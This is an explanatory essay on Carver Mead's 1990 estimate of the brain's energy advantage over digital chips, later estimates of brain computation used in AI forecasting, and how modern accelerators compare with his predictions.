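# Carver Mead's 1990 comparison of brain and silicon, and his forecast for neuromorphic hardware

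## Mead's 1990 calculation and what he predicted

Neuromorphic engineering is the design of electronic circuits based on the organizing principles of nervous systems. The American chip designer Carver Mead coined the word "neuromorphic" and made the case for the field in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, an invited paper in the October 1990 issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE*. He compared the energy that brains and digital computers use for each step of computation. By his figures, the brain was a billion times more efficient than the chips of 1990 and ten million times more efficient than the best digital chip he could imagine. Forecasters of artificial intelligence later used similar operation counts to estimate how fast an ordinary computer would have to run to match a person.

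Mead was a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he had taught for more than thirty years. He and Lynn Conway had written the standard textbook on large-scale chip design. He spent the 1980s building chips modelled on the eye and the ear. The best known is the silicon retina, a light-sensing chip he developed with his student Misha Mahowald.

### Terms, and the choice of energy as the measure

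In a transistor, the voltage on one terminal, called the gate, controls how much current flows between two others. Digital circuits use transistors only as switches. They treat every voltage as either 0 or 1, and designers combine transistors into logic circuits (AND, OR, NOT), then combine those into circuits that do arithmetic. In an analog circuit, a voltage or current can take any value within a range, and that value directly represents a quantity.

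Nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. A synapse is the junction where a pulse from one neuron acts on the next.

An operation is one basic step of computation, and what counts as basic depends on the analyst. Mead counted each step of a microprocessor as one operation, and did the same for each arrival of a nerve pulse at a synapse. Energy per operation is power divided by operations per second. A watt is one joule (J) per second, so a device that draws 1 W and performs ten operations per second uses 0.1 J per operation.

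Mead chose energy as his measure because he thought the cost of computing had always followed it. The buyer of a computer pays for the chip and for the power supply, fans, circuit boards and boxes that deliver energy and remove heat. Each new technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, had lowered the energy used per step. His example was the Whirlwind, an early computer at MIT that did less computation than a 1990 wristwatch. The cost of computation had fallen about ten-million-fold since then, but no machine could yet do what an insect's brain does with sights and sounds. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, a retrospective on the field, Mead (2022) kept energy as the central measure but granted that other commercial considerations often decide which technology people use.

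### The arithmetic

A typical microprocessor of 1990 performed about ten million operations a second on about one watt, so each operation used 10⁻⁷ J. A whole computer used about 10⁻⁵ J per operation, a hundred times as much.

Mead then asked how far digital chips could improve. He had analysed the physical limits of transistors in the late 1960s and judged that the results had held up well. The smallest transistors of 1990 measured about one micrometre. He expected manufacturers to shrink them tenfold within ten years, and he thought much smaller devices would not work. Shrinking both length and width tenfold fits a hundred times as many transistors in the same area, and he assumed the energy per operation would fall by about the same factor. That gives 10⁻⁹ J per operation for the ultimate digital chip. He allowed for the invention of a new class of device, but thought that no known class,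 including superconducting devices, would do better.

Mead estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second by multiplying its number of synapses by the average rate at which pulses reach them, about ten a second. But the paper gives the number of synapses as 10¹⁶, which would make the total 10¹⁷. Joe Carlsmith pointed out the inconsistency in a 2020 report on brain computation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; a count of 10¹⁵ synapses would give Mead's total. Mead put the brain's power at "a few watts", so each operation would use roughly 10⁻¹⁶ J. Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, gives 12 W, which would raise the energy per operation about tenfold.

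| System | Operations per second | Power | Energy per operation | Multiple of the brain's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole computer, 1990 | not given | not given | 10⁻⁵ J | 10¹¹ |
| Microprocessor chip, 1990 | 10⁷ | 1 W | 10⁻⁷ J | 10⁹ |
| Best digital chip Mead could envisage | not given | not given | 10⁻⁹ J | 10⁷ |
| Silicon retina | 10⁷ | 10⁻⁴ W | 10⁻¹¹ J | 10⁵ |
| Brain | 10¹⁶ | a few watts | 10⁻¹⁶ J | 1 |

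The factors of one billion and ten million are the second and third entries in the last column. A digital machine that performed 10¹⁶ operations a second at 10⁻⁹ J each would draw 10⁷ W, or 10 megawatts. Mead gave this figure for matching one brain, and it covers only the chips. He expected a complete machine to use 100 to 1,000 times more energy than its chips, so by his numbers the whole machine would draw between one and ten gigawatts, the output of one or several large power stations.

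The two sides of the ratio measure different operations. Stanford's *Our Technology*, from a laboratory that builds neuromorphic chips, gives the units as energy per instruction for the computer and energy per synaptic activation for the brain. Mead called the brain's operations "complex", which suggests that he thought a synaptic event did at least as much work as an instruction, but he didn't say how many instructions it equaled. The brain's advantage would be a hundred times larger than he calculated if one synaptic event did the work of a hundred instructions, and a hundred times smaller if one instruction did the work of a hundred synaptic events.

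### Where the energy went

Mead rejected one possible explanation for the brain's efficiency, that computing with single molecules inherently takes less energy than computing with pieces of silicon. If that were true, silicon could not match the brain's efficiency. Nerve membranes do contain channels, which are single molecules that let charged atoms through. But a membrane changes its conductance using large populations of channels, much as a transistor uses large populations of electrons.

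He supported this with a comparison of single devices. Charging the gate of a minimum-size transistor from 0 to 1 took about 10⁻¹³ J in 1990, and he expected this to fall to about 10⁻¹⁵ J in ten years, within a factor of ten of his figure for a synapse. He called the functions of the transistor and the synapse only "loosely comparable". *Neural computation in analog VLSI* (1989), an earlier chapter of his, makes the same point in its abstract. It says that nervous systems use less than a millionth of the power of advanced digital signal processors on a similar task, while single silicon devices come much closer to their biological counterparts.

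So the waste had to come from how engineers used the transistors. A digital operation used 10⁻⁷ J, a million times the energy needed to switch one transistor (10⁻¹³ J), and Mead split that ratio into two factors.

Wires accounted for a factor of about 100. To change a signal from 0 to 1, a circuit has to charge both the gate of the next transistor and the wire leading to it. The energy needed rises with their capacitance, the amount of charge they hold per volt, and nearly all of that capacitance is in the wire. The remaining factor of 10,000 arose because a typical digital design switched about 10,000 transistors to perform a single operation.

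Mead thought engineers could recover the first loss with either digital or analog technology by arranging the computation to keep data close to where the circuit uses them. His group had built digital chips this way and cut power by a factor of 10 to 100. In 2022, Mead repeated the analysis for the general-purpose hardware of 2010. He put the loss from moving data at a factor of more than 1,000, with at least another factor of 1,000 for any signal that has to leave the chip.

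This concession weakens the ten-million figure more than Mead acknowledges in the 1990 paper. His estimate of 10⁻⁹ J per operation for the ultimate digital chip multiplies a transistor energy of 10⁻¹⁵ J by the entire million-fold overhead. If designers recovered the full factor of 100 by keeping data local, the same transistors would use 10⁻¹¹ J per operation, and the brain's advantage would shrink to 100,000. Mead's 10-megawatt machine is in effect a 1990 design with smaller transistors, and a digital chip built for local computation could be more efficient without new physics.

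### Computing with the physics of the device

Mead attributed the factor of 10,000 to the way digital circuits use transistors. A transistor's current depends on its voltages in a smooth, fairly complicated way. Digital designers discard all of this except two states and then, as Mead put it, use AND and OR gates "to reinvent the multiply". He argued that only circuits that computed with the transistor's own behaviour could avoid this inefficiency, and he named several useful functions that the physics provides almost directly.

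The first is the exponential. At a given temperature, the number of electrons or ions with enough energy to cross a barrier falls exponentially as the barrier rises. A voltage that raises or lowers the barrier therefore changes the current exponentially: I ∝ e^(V/V₀), where V₀ is a constant for the device. Nerve membranes and transistors at low voltages both follow this law. Scientific American's *Neuroelectronics Make Smarter Computer Chips* (2013) describes Mead's circuits as "sub-threshold", meaning they work at voltages too small to flip an ordinary computer bit. Because e^(a+b) equals e^a times e^b, a circuit can multiply currents by adding voltages.

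Addition is even simpler and only requires joining wires, because the current flowing out of a junction equals the sum of the currents flowing in (Kirchhoff's current law). The capacitance at the junction also integrates the current over time, which a digital machine would do in many small steps.

For memory, Mead used the floating gate, a transistor gate completely surrounded by insulating silicon dioxide. Charge placed on it stays for years. Manufacturers had sold digital memories based on this principle since 1971, but the stored charge can have any value, so a floating gate can also hold an analog quantity.

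Mead later showed how these parts can perform the central calculation of an artificial neural network, which multiplies each input by a stored weight and adds up the results. Each transistor stores a weight as charge on its floating gate. The input arrives as a voltage, and the output current is approximately the product of the input and the weight. When many of these transistors are connected to one wire, the wire carries the weighted sum. The circuit doesn't have to read weights from a separate memory, and a single transistor replaces a digital multiplier.

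Analog circuits gain this efficiency but lose precision. No two transistors are identical, and small differences that a digital circuit can ignore cause errors in an analog one. In 1990 Mead proposed to solve this with adaptation, in which circuits adjust themselves to cancel the differences. In 2022 he described another difficulty. Errors and noise build up as an analog signal passes from stage to stage, whereas digital circuits restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step. Any large analog system would therefore have to restore its signals every few stages.

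### The silicon retina as evidence

Mead based his argument partly on working hardware. By 1990 his group had designed and tested hundreds of test chips and several dozen complete systems, all made with ordinary commercial manufacturing. *Neural Hardware for Vision* (Mead, 1987) describes an early retina with 48 by 48 light-sensitive pixels and about 100,000 transistors on a chip roughly five millimetres across.

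Each pixel first takes the logarithm of the light falling on it. The light from an object is the product of the illumination and the object's reflectance, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, which makes smooth changes in lighting easier to separate from the object itself. Each pixel also connects to six neighbours through a network of resistive elements. The voltage at each point in this network settles at a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, with nearer ones counting for more. In Mahowald's version, a pixel's output is the difference between its own signal and that local average.

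As a result, evenly lit areas produce little output and edges produce a lot. Mead compared this with a television camera at a baseball game. The camera sets its range from the average brightness of the whole scene, so when it pans from the sunlit field to the shaded stands, one turns white and the other black. The retina sets its range separately in each neighbourhood and keeps the detail in both. The network also takes time to settle, so it averages over the recent past, and its output responds to change as well as to edges. The chip does all this without executing a sequence of instructions.

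The transistors in the first retinas were so badly mismatched that the chips produced a random pattern under perfectly uniform light. The group then built a version with a floating gate in every pixel and used ultraviolet light to make the insulation leak slightly. If a pixel's output was too high, its gate charged in the direction that lowered the output, and if it was too low, in the direction that raised it, until the pixels' outputs matched. Mead saw a general principle of learning in this. A circuit predicts its input, passes on only the prediction error, and uses that error to correct the prediction. The retina's prediction, that the image is uniform and does not change, is very crude, but he thought layers of such circuits could build models of the world while cancelling their own defects.

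Mead estimated that the silicon retina performed the equivalent of 10⁷ operations a second on 10⁻⁴ W, or 10⁻¹¹ J per operation. That made it four orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than digital circuits in the same technology, but five orders less efficient than the brain.

The comparison is rough. A circuit that settles continuously has no steps to count, and Mead did not explain how he arrived at the "equivalent" number. The digital figure of 10⁻⁷ J is also the one he gave for a general-purpose microprocessor, while the retina does one fixed job and moves data only between neighbours. His own digital chips with local data had already cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 100. Compared with those chips, the retina's advantage falls to a factor of 100 to 1,000, which is still large.

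### Whole wafers

Manufacturers make chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon then about 15 centimetres across. They cut the wafer into several hundred chips, package each one, and wire them together again on circuit boards. Many groups had tried to skip these steps and use the whole wafer as one digital device, and all had failed. A single faulty transistor or wire can ruin a digital chip, and several hundred working chips side by side give off more than 100 W of heat. Mead believed adaptive analog circuits would avoid both problems. They would learn to ignore dead components, and a wafer of them would give off only a few hundred milliwatts, which ordinary air could carry away.

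He expected such a wafer to perform about 10¹³ operations a second. That implies a few times 10⁻¹⁴ J per operation, which is a few hundred times more efficient than the retina. A thousand wafers would then match his figure for the brain's operations per second while using a few hundred watts.

There remained the worry that a flat wafer could not hold the wiring of a solid brain. Mead answered it with a short calculation. Let W be the width of a wire and p(L) the density of wires of length L for each neuron. The area that each neuron needs for its wiring is then

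A = ∫ W·L·p(L) dL, taken from L = 1 to the full length of the structure, L_max.

If p(L) falls as 1/L², the integral is W·ln(L_max), which increases very slowly as the structure grows. If long wires are more common than that, wiring soon leaves no room for anything else. In three dimensions, the wire's cross-section replaces its width and the integral is otherwise the same. A third dimension lets a neuron reach more neighbours, but long wires have to be just as rare. Mead added that the human cortex is itself close to a sheet, about a metre on each side and a millimetre thick when stretched out.

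### The predictions

Mead gave no date for human-level artificial intelligence, and he expected knowledge of the brain to lag well behind the technology even once the wafers existed. His forecasts concern hardware, and they are specific enough to check:

1. Within ten years, by about 2000, the smallest transistor features would shrink tenfold, from about 1 micrometre to about 0.1, and would then be close to the fundamental physical limit.
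2. Digital circuits would gain at most a factor of about 100 over 1990 in density and in energy efficiency, which would leave the best chip near 10⁻⁹ J per operation and the brain ten million times ahead.
3. The energy needed to charge the gate of a minimum-size transistor would fall to about 10⁻¹⁵ J by about 2000.
4. Within one or two decades, by 2000 to 2010, engineers would be running whole wafers as single adaptive analog systems, each performing about 10¹³ operations a second on a few hundred milliwatts.
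5. Adaptive analog systems would use 10,000 times less power and 100 times less silicon than comparable digital ones, an advantage that Mead inferred from the chips he had already built and expected to carry over to much larger systems.

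## How many operations the brain performs, and what forecasters did with the number

Mead's 10¹⁶ operations a second came from a method that many other writers used, before and after him. It multiplies three quantities:

operations per second = number of synapses × average pulses per second at each synapse × operations per pulse

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) collects nine estimates of this kind, ranging from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle reached the same total as Mead a year before Mead's paper, in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a figure of 10¹⁷ in 1998, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published 2 × 10¹⁶ in 1999.

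| Estimate | Synapses | Pulses per second at each | Operations per pulse | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Mead, 1990 | 10¹⁶ (as Carlsmith quotes it) | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 (counted in bits) | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

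The estimated totals are closer to each other than the inputs used to calculate them. Kurzweil used a tenth of Merkle's synapse count and twenty times his pulse rate, and the two differences nearly cancel. The estimates also aren't independent. As Carlsmith pointed out, they differ mainly in the synapse count and the pulse rate, so if the basic approach is wrong, all of them are wrong.

The inconsistency Carlsmith noticed is in Mead's row. Mead's 10 megawatts and his efficiency ratios all follow from a total of 10¹⁶, so the error is almost certainly in the synapse count, and it doesn't affect his conclusions.

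### Fewer pulses, and more energy for each

The pulse rate is a more serious problem. Neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but they seldom do, and the average is hard to measure because recording methods tend to pick out the most active cells. The brain's energy use is a better guide. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who worked out how much energy each pulse uses and how many pulses the brain's energy supply can support. Lennie estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 pulses a second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. Mead's figure of ten a second is close to 13.

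Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 pulse a second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, between ten and a thousand times fewer than Mead's total. The brain also uses more power than Mead's "few watts". Most estimates fall between 10 and 20 W, though perhaps 40% of that goes to housekeeping, such as making proteins and fats, rather than to signalling. The lower operation count and the higher power both raise the energy per synaptic operation.

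| Assumptions | Power | Synaptic operations per second | Energy per operation | Multiple of Mead's figure | Brain's lead over a 10⁻⁹ J digital chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mead's | a few watts | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ J | 1 | 10,000,000 |
| Low power without housekeeping, many pulses | 6 W | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 60 | about 170,000 |
| Full power, middling pulses | 20 W | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ J | 2,000 | 5,000 |
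| Full power, few pulses | 20 W | 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² J | 20,000 | 500 |

On the middle assumptions, the best digital chip Mead could imagine would be 5,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain. A machine built from such chips would need 100 kilowatts to process as many pulses as the brain does, a hundredth of the power Mead calculated.

Merkle had already found a higher energy than Mead's by a more direct method. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a pulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges and recharges a stretch of membrane that behaves like a capacitor, so the energy is ½CV². With a capacitance of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage of 0.11 volts, this is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J per millimetre. He then estimated that a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre, because a person recognises an image in about a tenth of a second, which leaves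 time for at most 100 synapses along a path of roughly 100 millimetres. Carrying the pulse to the synapse would therefore take fifty times the energy Mead allowed for the whole operation. Merkle chose a small fibre, so most pulses would use more energy than he calculated.

The brain does the same things on the same power whichever pulse count is right, so if the count is lower, each pulse accounts for more of the work. That makes it harder to defend treating a pulse as equal to one computer instruction, as the ratio in the last column does.

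### Moravec's route through the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how much computing it takes to do the job of one well-understood piece of nervous tissue. He then scaled up to the whole brain, which avoided counting synapses. He had introduced this approach in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

He chose the retina, because robot vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, each reporting differences in light over space or time in one small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement, so:

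10⁶ patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

Moravec's figure measures something different from Mead's. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it comes to only 1,000 instructions a second for each, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was assuming efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand or so neurons do together.

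The weak step in Moravec's estimate is scaling by volume. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many, so scaling by neurons would have given 10¹². Merkle did a similar calculation in 1989, scaling by neurons with a wide range for the brain's total, and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴. Moravec's starting figure for the retina may also be too low. Carlsmith notes that, besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

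Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and other values were just as plausible, so the comparison gives his estimate little support.

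### From an operation count to a date

Forecasters estimated how fast the brain computes, extrapolated the price of computing, and found the year in which a machine of that speed would become affordable. Moravec put the largest supercomputers of 1998 within a factor of a hundred of the brain. He didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because machines costing tens of millions of dollars had more valuable uses than imitating one person. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense when their hardware cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s the doubling time seemed to be down to 12 months. At that pace, the $1,000 machine would arrive in the 2020s. Kurzweil used the same method with his own estimate of the brain's capacity. He expected computers to reach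 it around 2020 and human-level AI to follow about ten years later.

Because computing per dollar grows so quickly, such a date depends little on the brain estimate. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a tenfold error in the operation count moves the date by only 3.3 years. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ then corresponds to a range of dates about 13 years wide, or 27 years if doubling takes two years. Forecasters could therefore disagree by a factor of a hundred about the brain and still name dates in neighbouring decades.

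The argument depends on the trend continuing, and Moravec and Mead differed on this point. When Moravec wrote, the industry was approaching feature sizes of 0.1 micrometres, which Mead had placed near the physical limit, and newspapers were warning that progress might soon end. Moravec recalled that engineers had given the same warnings in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features measured 3 micrometres, and that manufacturers had then solved each problem in turn. He expected them to do so again, with new kinds of device if necessary.

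Mead's number is the same kind of estimate as the forecasters', but he used it to argue almost the opposite. He granted that a digital machine could match the brain's rate, but objected to the 10 megawatts it would need. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the chips alone would cost $1,000 an hour. Neuromorphic engineers have read him the same way, and Stanford's laboratory cites his paper as a forecast of an efficiency gap. Moravec and Kurzweil each based their dates on their own estimates.

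### Software and training

Kurzweil and Moravec both recognized that fast enough hardware would still need a program, and that in the 1990s nobody knew how to write one that could think like a person. Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software. Moravec replied that software had so far improved about as fast as researchers got better machines. Vision programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS, complicated grey patches at 10 MIPS, and roads at 100 MIPS. Programs for reading printed text had improved in the same way. Those of the late 1980s used hand-built feature detectors, and once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples.

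Later events gave this reply some support. In his 2022 retrospective, Mead described how Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 with a neural network that took six days to train on two graphics processors. The three wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster processors and larger datasets. But hardware was only part of the explanation, because their success also took a hard year of engineering and several new techniques.

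Machine learning strengthened the objection, though, because a program that learns has to run many times before it is useful. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic steps to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Suppose that a brain-like system runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, per second) and has to learn from a billion seconds of experience, which is about 32 years. A computer just fast enough to run the system in real time would take 32 years to train it, and one a thousand times faster would take about 12 days. Moravec had foreseen something like this. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, that would do the learning once and copy the result into every robot.

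Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used his estimates of the brain's computation, along with other estimates and assumptions, to forecast when people would be able to train various kinds of AI system. The brain figure still matters in her forecast, because a system that takes more computation to run also takes more to train. But the date also depends on how much experience the system needs during training, which can't be calculated from a count of synapses.

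### What one pulse is worth

Mead and Merkle gave little argument for counting a pulse at a synapse as one operation, but there is a reasonable case for it. An arriving pulse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program can represent that change with a single addition. Synaptic strengths also don't seem to be very precise, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough to represent them.

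A real synapse does more than this. Its effect on the voltage rises and fades over some milliseconds, and Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 arithmetic steps per pulse for that alone. Synapses also change with experience. Dendrites, the branches that receive the pulses, can combine their inputs in complicated ways before anything reaches the cell body. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per pulse for such effects, which raised his upper estimate to 10¹⁹ a second. Carlsmith's survey also includes totals of 10²¹, some from counting what dendrites might compute and others from counting proteins or structures inside the cell. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain would take from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, depending on whether the simulation follows populations of neurons or single molecules.

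The very large numbers depend on the assumption that all this detail matters to what the brain does. Carlsmith tests that assumption on Nvidia's V100, an AI chip whose speed is known. The V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the count would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. Recordings from networks of thousands of neurons suggest that about ten variables can describe most of their joint activity. The brain may also use many unreliable cells to represent one quantity that a computer could store as a single number.

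Physics also sets an upper limit on the count. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J, so a brain running on 20 W can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, one must also assume that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such a step. Physicists Carlsmith consulted found both assumptions likely. He put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough.

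Those are judgements about what would be *enough*, given the right software. Carlsmith doubts that the brain has a single "equivalent" speed. The brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends pulses through synapses, and either could serve as the basic operation. In his words, "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it." This affects Mead more than the forecasters, because his ratio depends directly on the unit chosen. The forecasters needed only a machine that was big enough, and could allow for a wide margin of error.

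### Moving data instead of computing

Large computers often spend more time and energy moving numbers than doing arithmetic on them, and the brain may be similar, since much of its bulk is wiring. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, therefore compares the two by how fast they move information. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is the number of links a computer follows each second while searching a large random network in the standard test. For the brain, AI Impacts counted each pulse crossing a synapse as one link followed. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 pulses a second per synapse, the brain scores between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴. The best supercomputer of 2014, Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10¹³.

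AI Impacts presents this as a relatively independent check on the older estimates, but its figure for the brain comes from the same multiplication of synapses by pulse rate, with the same uncertainties. The computer, however, is measured only by how fast it delivers messages. This makes the brain's figure harder to match, because machines of the time could calculate much faster than they could communicate. AI Impacts converted its figure for the brain into FLOP/s using the ratio between the two measures in existing computers, and got about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, hundreds of times the number of pulses.

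AI Impacts acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. The test networks average 32 links per node, while a neuron has thousands. The test links are also random, which is probably the hardest case for a computer, whereas the brain's wiring is mostly local.

Katja Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, used the measure to estimate when hardware matching the brain's score would cost $100 an hour. In 2015 it would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. If the price fell tenfold every four years, which she called a fairly wild guess, it would reach $100 in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029. Hardware matching the brain at that price already existed by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and was about four years away by Kurzweil's.

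### How the hardware dates turned out

The prices that Carlsmith collected in 2020 provide a rough check on these forecasts. A V100 performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. It matched Moravec's figure for the brain in the first year of the decade he had named, but at ten times his target price. Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ would have taken 200 of these chips, or about $2 million. Spread over three years of continuous use, that is $76 an hour, so Grace's reading of Kurzweil was about right too. These calculations include only the chips and use their peak speed, which they reach only in low-precision arithmetic. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than any total in the first table.

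Moravec and Kurzweil were therefore roughly right about the price of computing, but the hardware arrived before anyone had software that could do everything a person can. Carlsmith warned in 2020 that having enough FLOP/s did not mean such systems were coming soon. The prices also leave out electricity, which was central to Mead's argument.

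## Whether digital chips stopped where Mead expected

Mead's forecast for digital chips was mainly about energy use, which can now be checked against manufacturers' published figures. He thought the best digital chip anyone could build would use about 10⁻⁹ J per operation, so 10¹⁶ operations a second would take 10 megawatts. By 2026 a single AI chip could perform that many arithmetic operations a second on less than a kilowatt. But each of these operations does much less than the microprocessor instruction Mead had in mind, and his forecast was fairly accurate if measured per instruction.

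### From 10 megawatts to 750 watts

The H100, which NVIDIA announced in 2022, is an accelerator, a digital chip specialised for the multiplications and additions of neural networks. NVIDIA gives its power as up to 700 W and its speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That speed applies only when half of the network's weights are zero and the chip can skip them. In its datasheet, NVIDIA halves the figure for ordinary calculations, to about 1.98 × 10¹⁵, so:

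700 W ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) = 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ J per operation

This is about 2,800 times less than Mead's minimum. Five H100s together perform 10¹⁶ operations a second and draw 3.5 kilowatts.

Newer chips use even less energy per operation, partly because they can work on 4-bit numbers. *Maia 200*, Microsoft's announcement of an accelerator introduced in January 2026, gives a speed of just over 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second and a power of 750 W. One chip therefore reaches Mead's total for the brain, at 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ J per operation. In a table reproduced in heise's *Microsoft Azure*, Microsoft estimates the power at 880 W, which would raise the energy per operation by about a sixth.

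Mead expected a complete machine to use 100 to 1,000 times more energy than its chips. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 of its newest GPUs, Rubin. At full speed, the site would perform 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations a second, using 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ J for each. At that efficiency, performing 10¹⁶ operations a second would take about 700 W, compared with the one to ten gigawatts that Mead's numbers imply.

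| Quantity | Mead's prediction | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest features | 0.1 micrometres by about 2000, close to the physical limit | wires about 0.01 micrometres wide | 10 times smaller than his limit |
| Transistor density | at most about 100 times that of 1990 | 10⁸ per mm² (H100) | probably over 100 times above his limit |
| Energy to switch a gate | 10⁻¹⁵ J by about 2000 | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, wires included (H100) | 20 times lower |
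| Energy per operation, chip only | 10⁻⁹ J at best | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ J (H100, 8-bit); 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ J (Maia 200, 4-bit) | 2,800 to 13,000 times lower |
| Power for 10¹⁶ operations per second, chips only | 10 MW | 3.5 kW (H100); 750 W (Maia 200) | 2,800 to 13,000 times lower |

### Transistors below the limit

By 1998 manufacturers were approaching features of 0.1 micrometres, as Mead had predicted, but transistors continued to work at smaller sizes. The name of the industry's "2 nanometre" generation no longer describes the size of anything on the chip. According to Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, transistor gates in that generation repeat every 42 to 45 nanometres and the closest wires every 20 to 22, which makes each wire roughly 10 nanometres wide.

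The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that each transistor therefore occupies a square about 0.1 micrometres on a side, the size Mead had set for the smallest single feature. Mead didn't state the density of 1990 chips, but his group's early retina had about 4,000 transistors per square millimetre. The H100 has 98 million, about 25,000 times as many. The comparison is loose because the retina was an analog research chip from 1987, but even if the ratio is ten times too high, the gain is well over a hundredfold. SemiWiki, a website on the chip industry, puts the densest processes of 2024 at just under 300 million transistors per square millimetre and estimates that new materials could make about 1,500 million possible in the 2030s.

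One obstacle to shrinking transistors was leakage, the current that flows through them when they are supposed to be off. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage power grew from 0.01% of switching power at 1 micrometre to about 10% at 0.1 micrometres. In the early 2000s, the industry projected that leakage power would exceed switching power within the decade. Manufacturers then adopted a transistor with a different shape, the FinFET, in which the gate wraps around a thin upright fin of silicon and controls the current better. Leakage fell by orders of magnitude. Mead had allowed for a new class of device, but a FinFET is still a silicon transistor.

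Smaller transistors also use less energy, because the energy to charge a gate or a wire is proportional to its capacitance and to the square of the voltage, and both fell. The H100's specifications give a rough average energy per switch. Its clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and about a tenth of the transistors on a typical chip switch in each cycle. At that rate, the H100 makes 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second on 700 W, which is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J per switch, including the energy to charge the wires. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) puts the minimum for conventional transistors at about 10⁻¹⁷ J, because they need a supply of at least half a volt. Mead's 10⁻¹⁵ J was well above this limit, but today's chips are fairly close to it.

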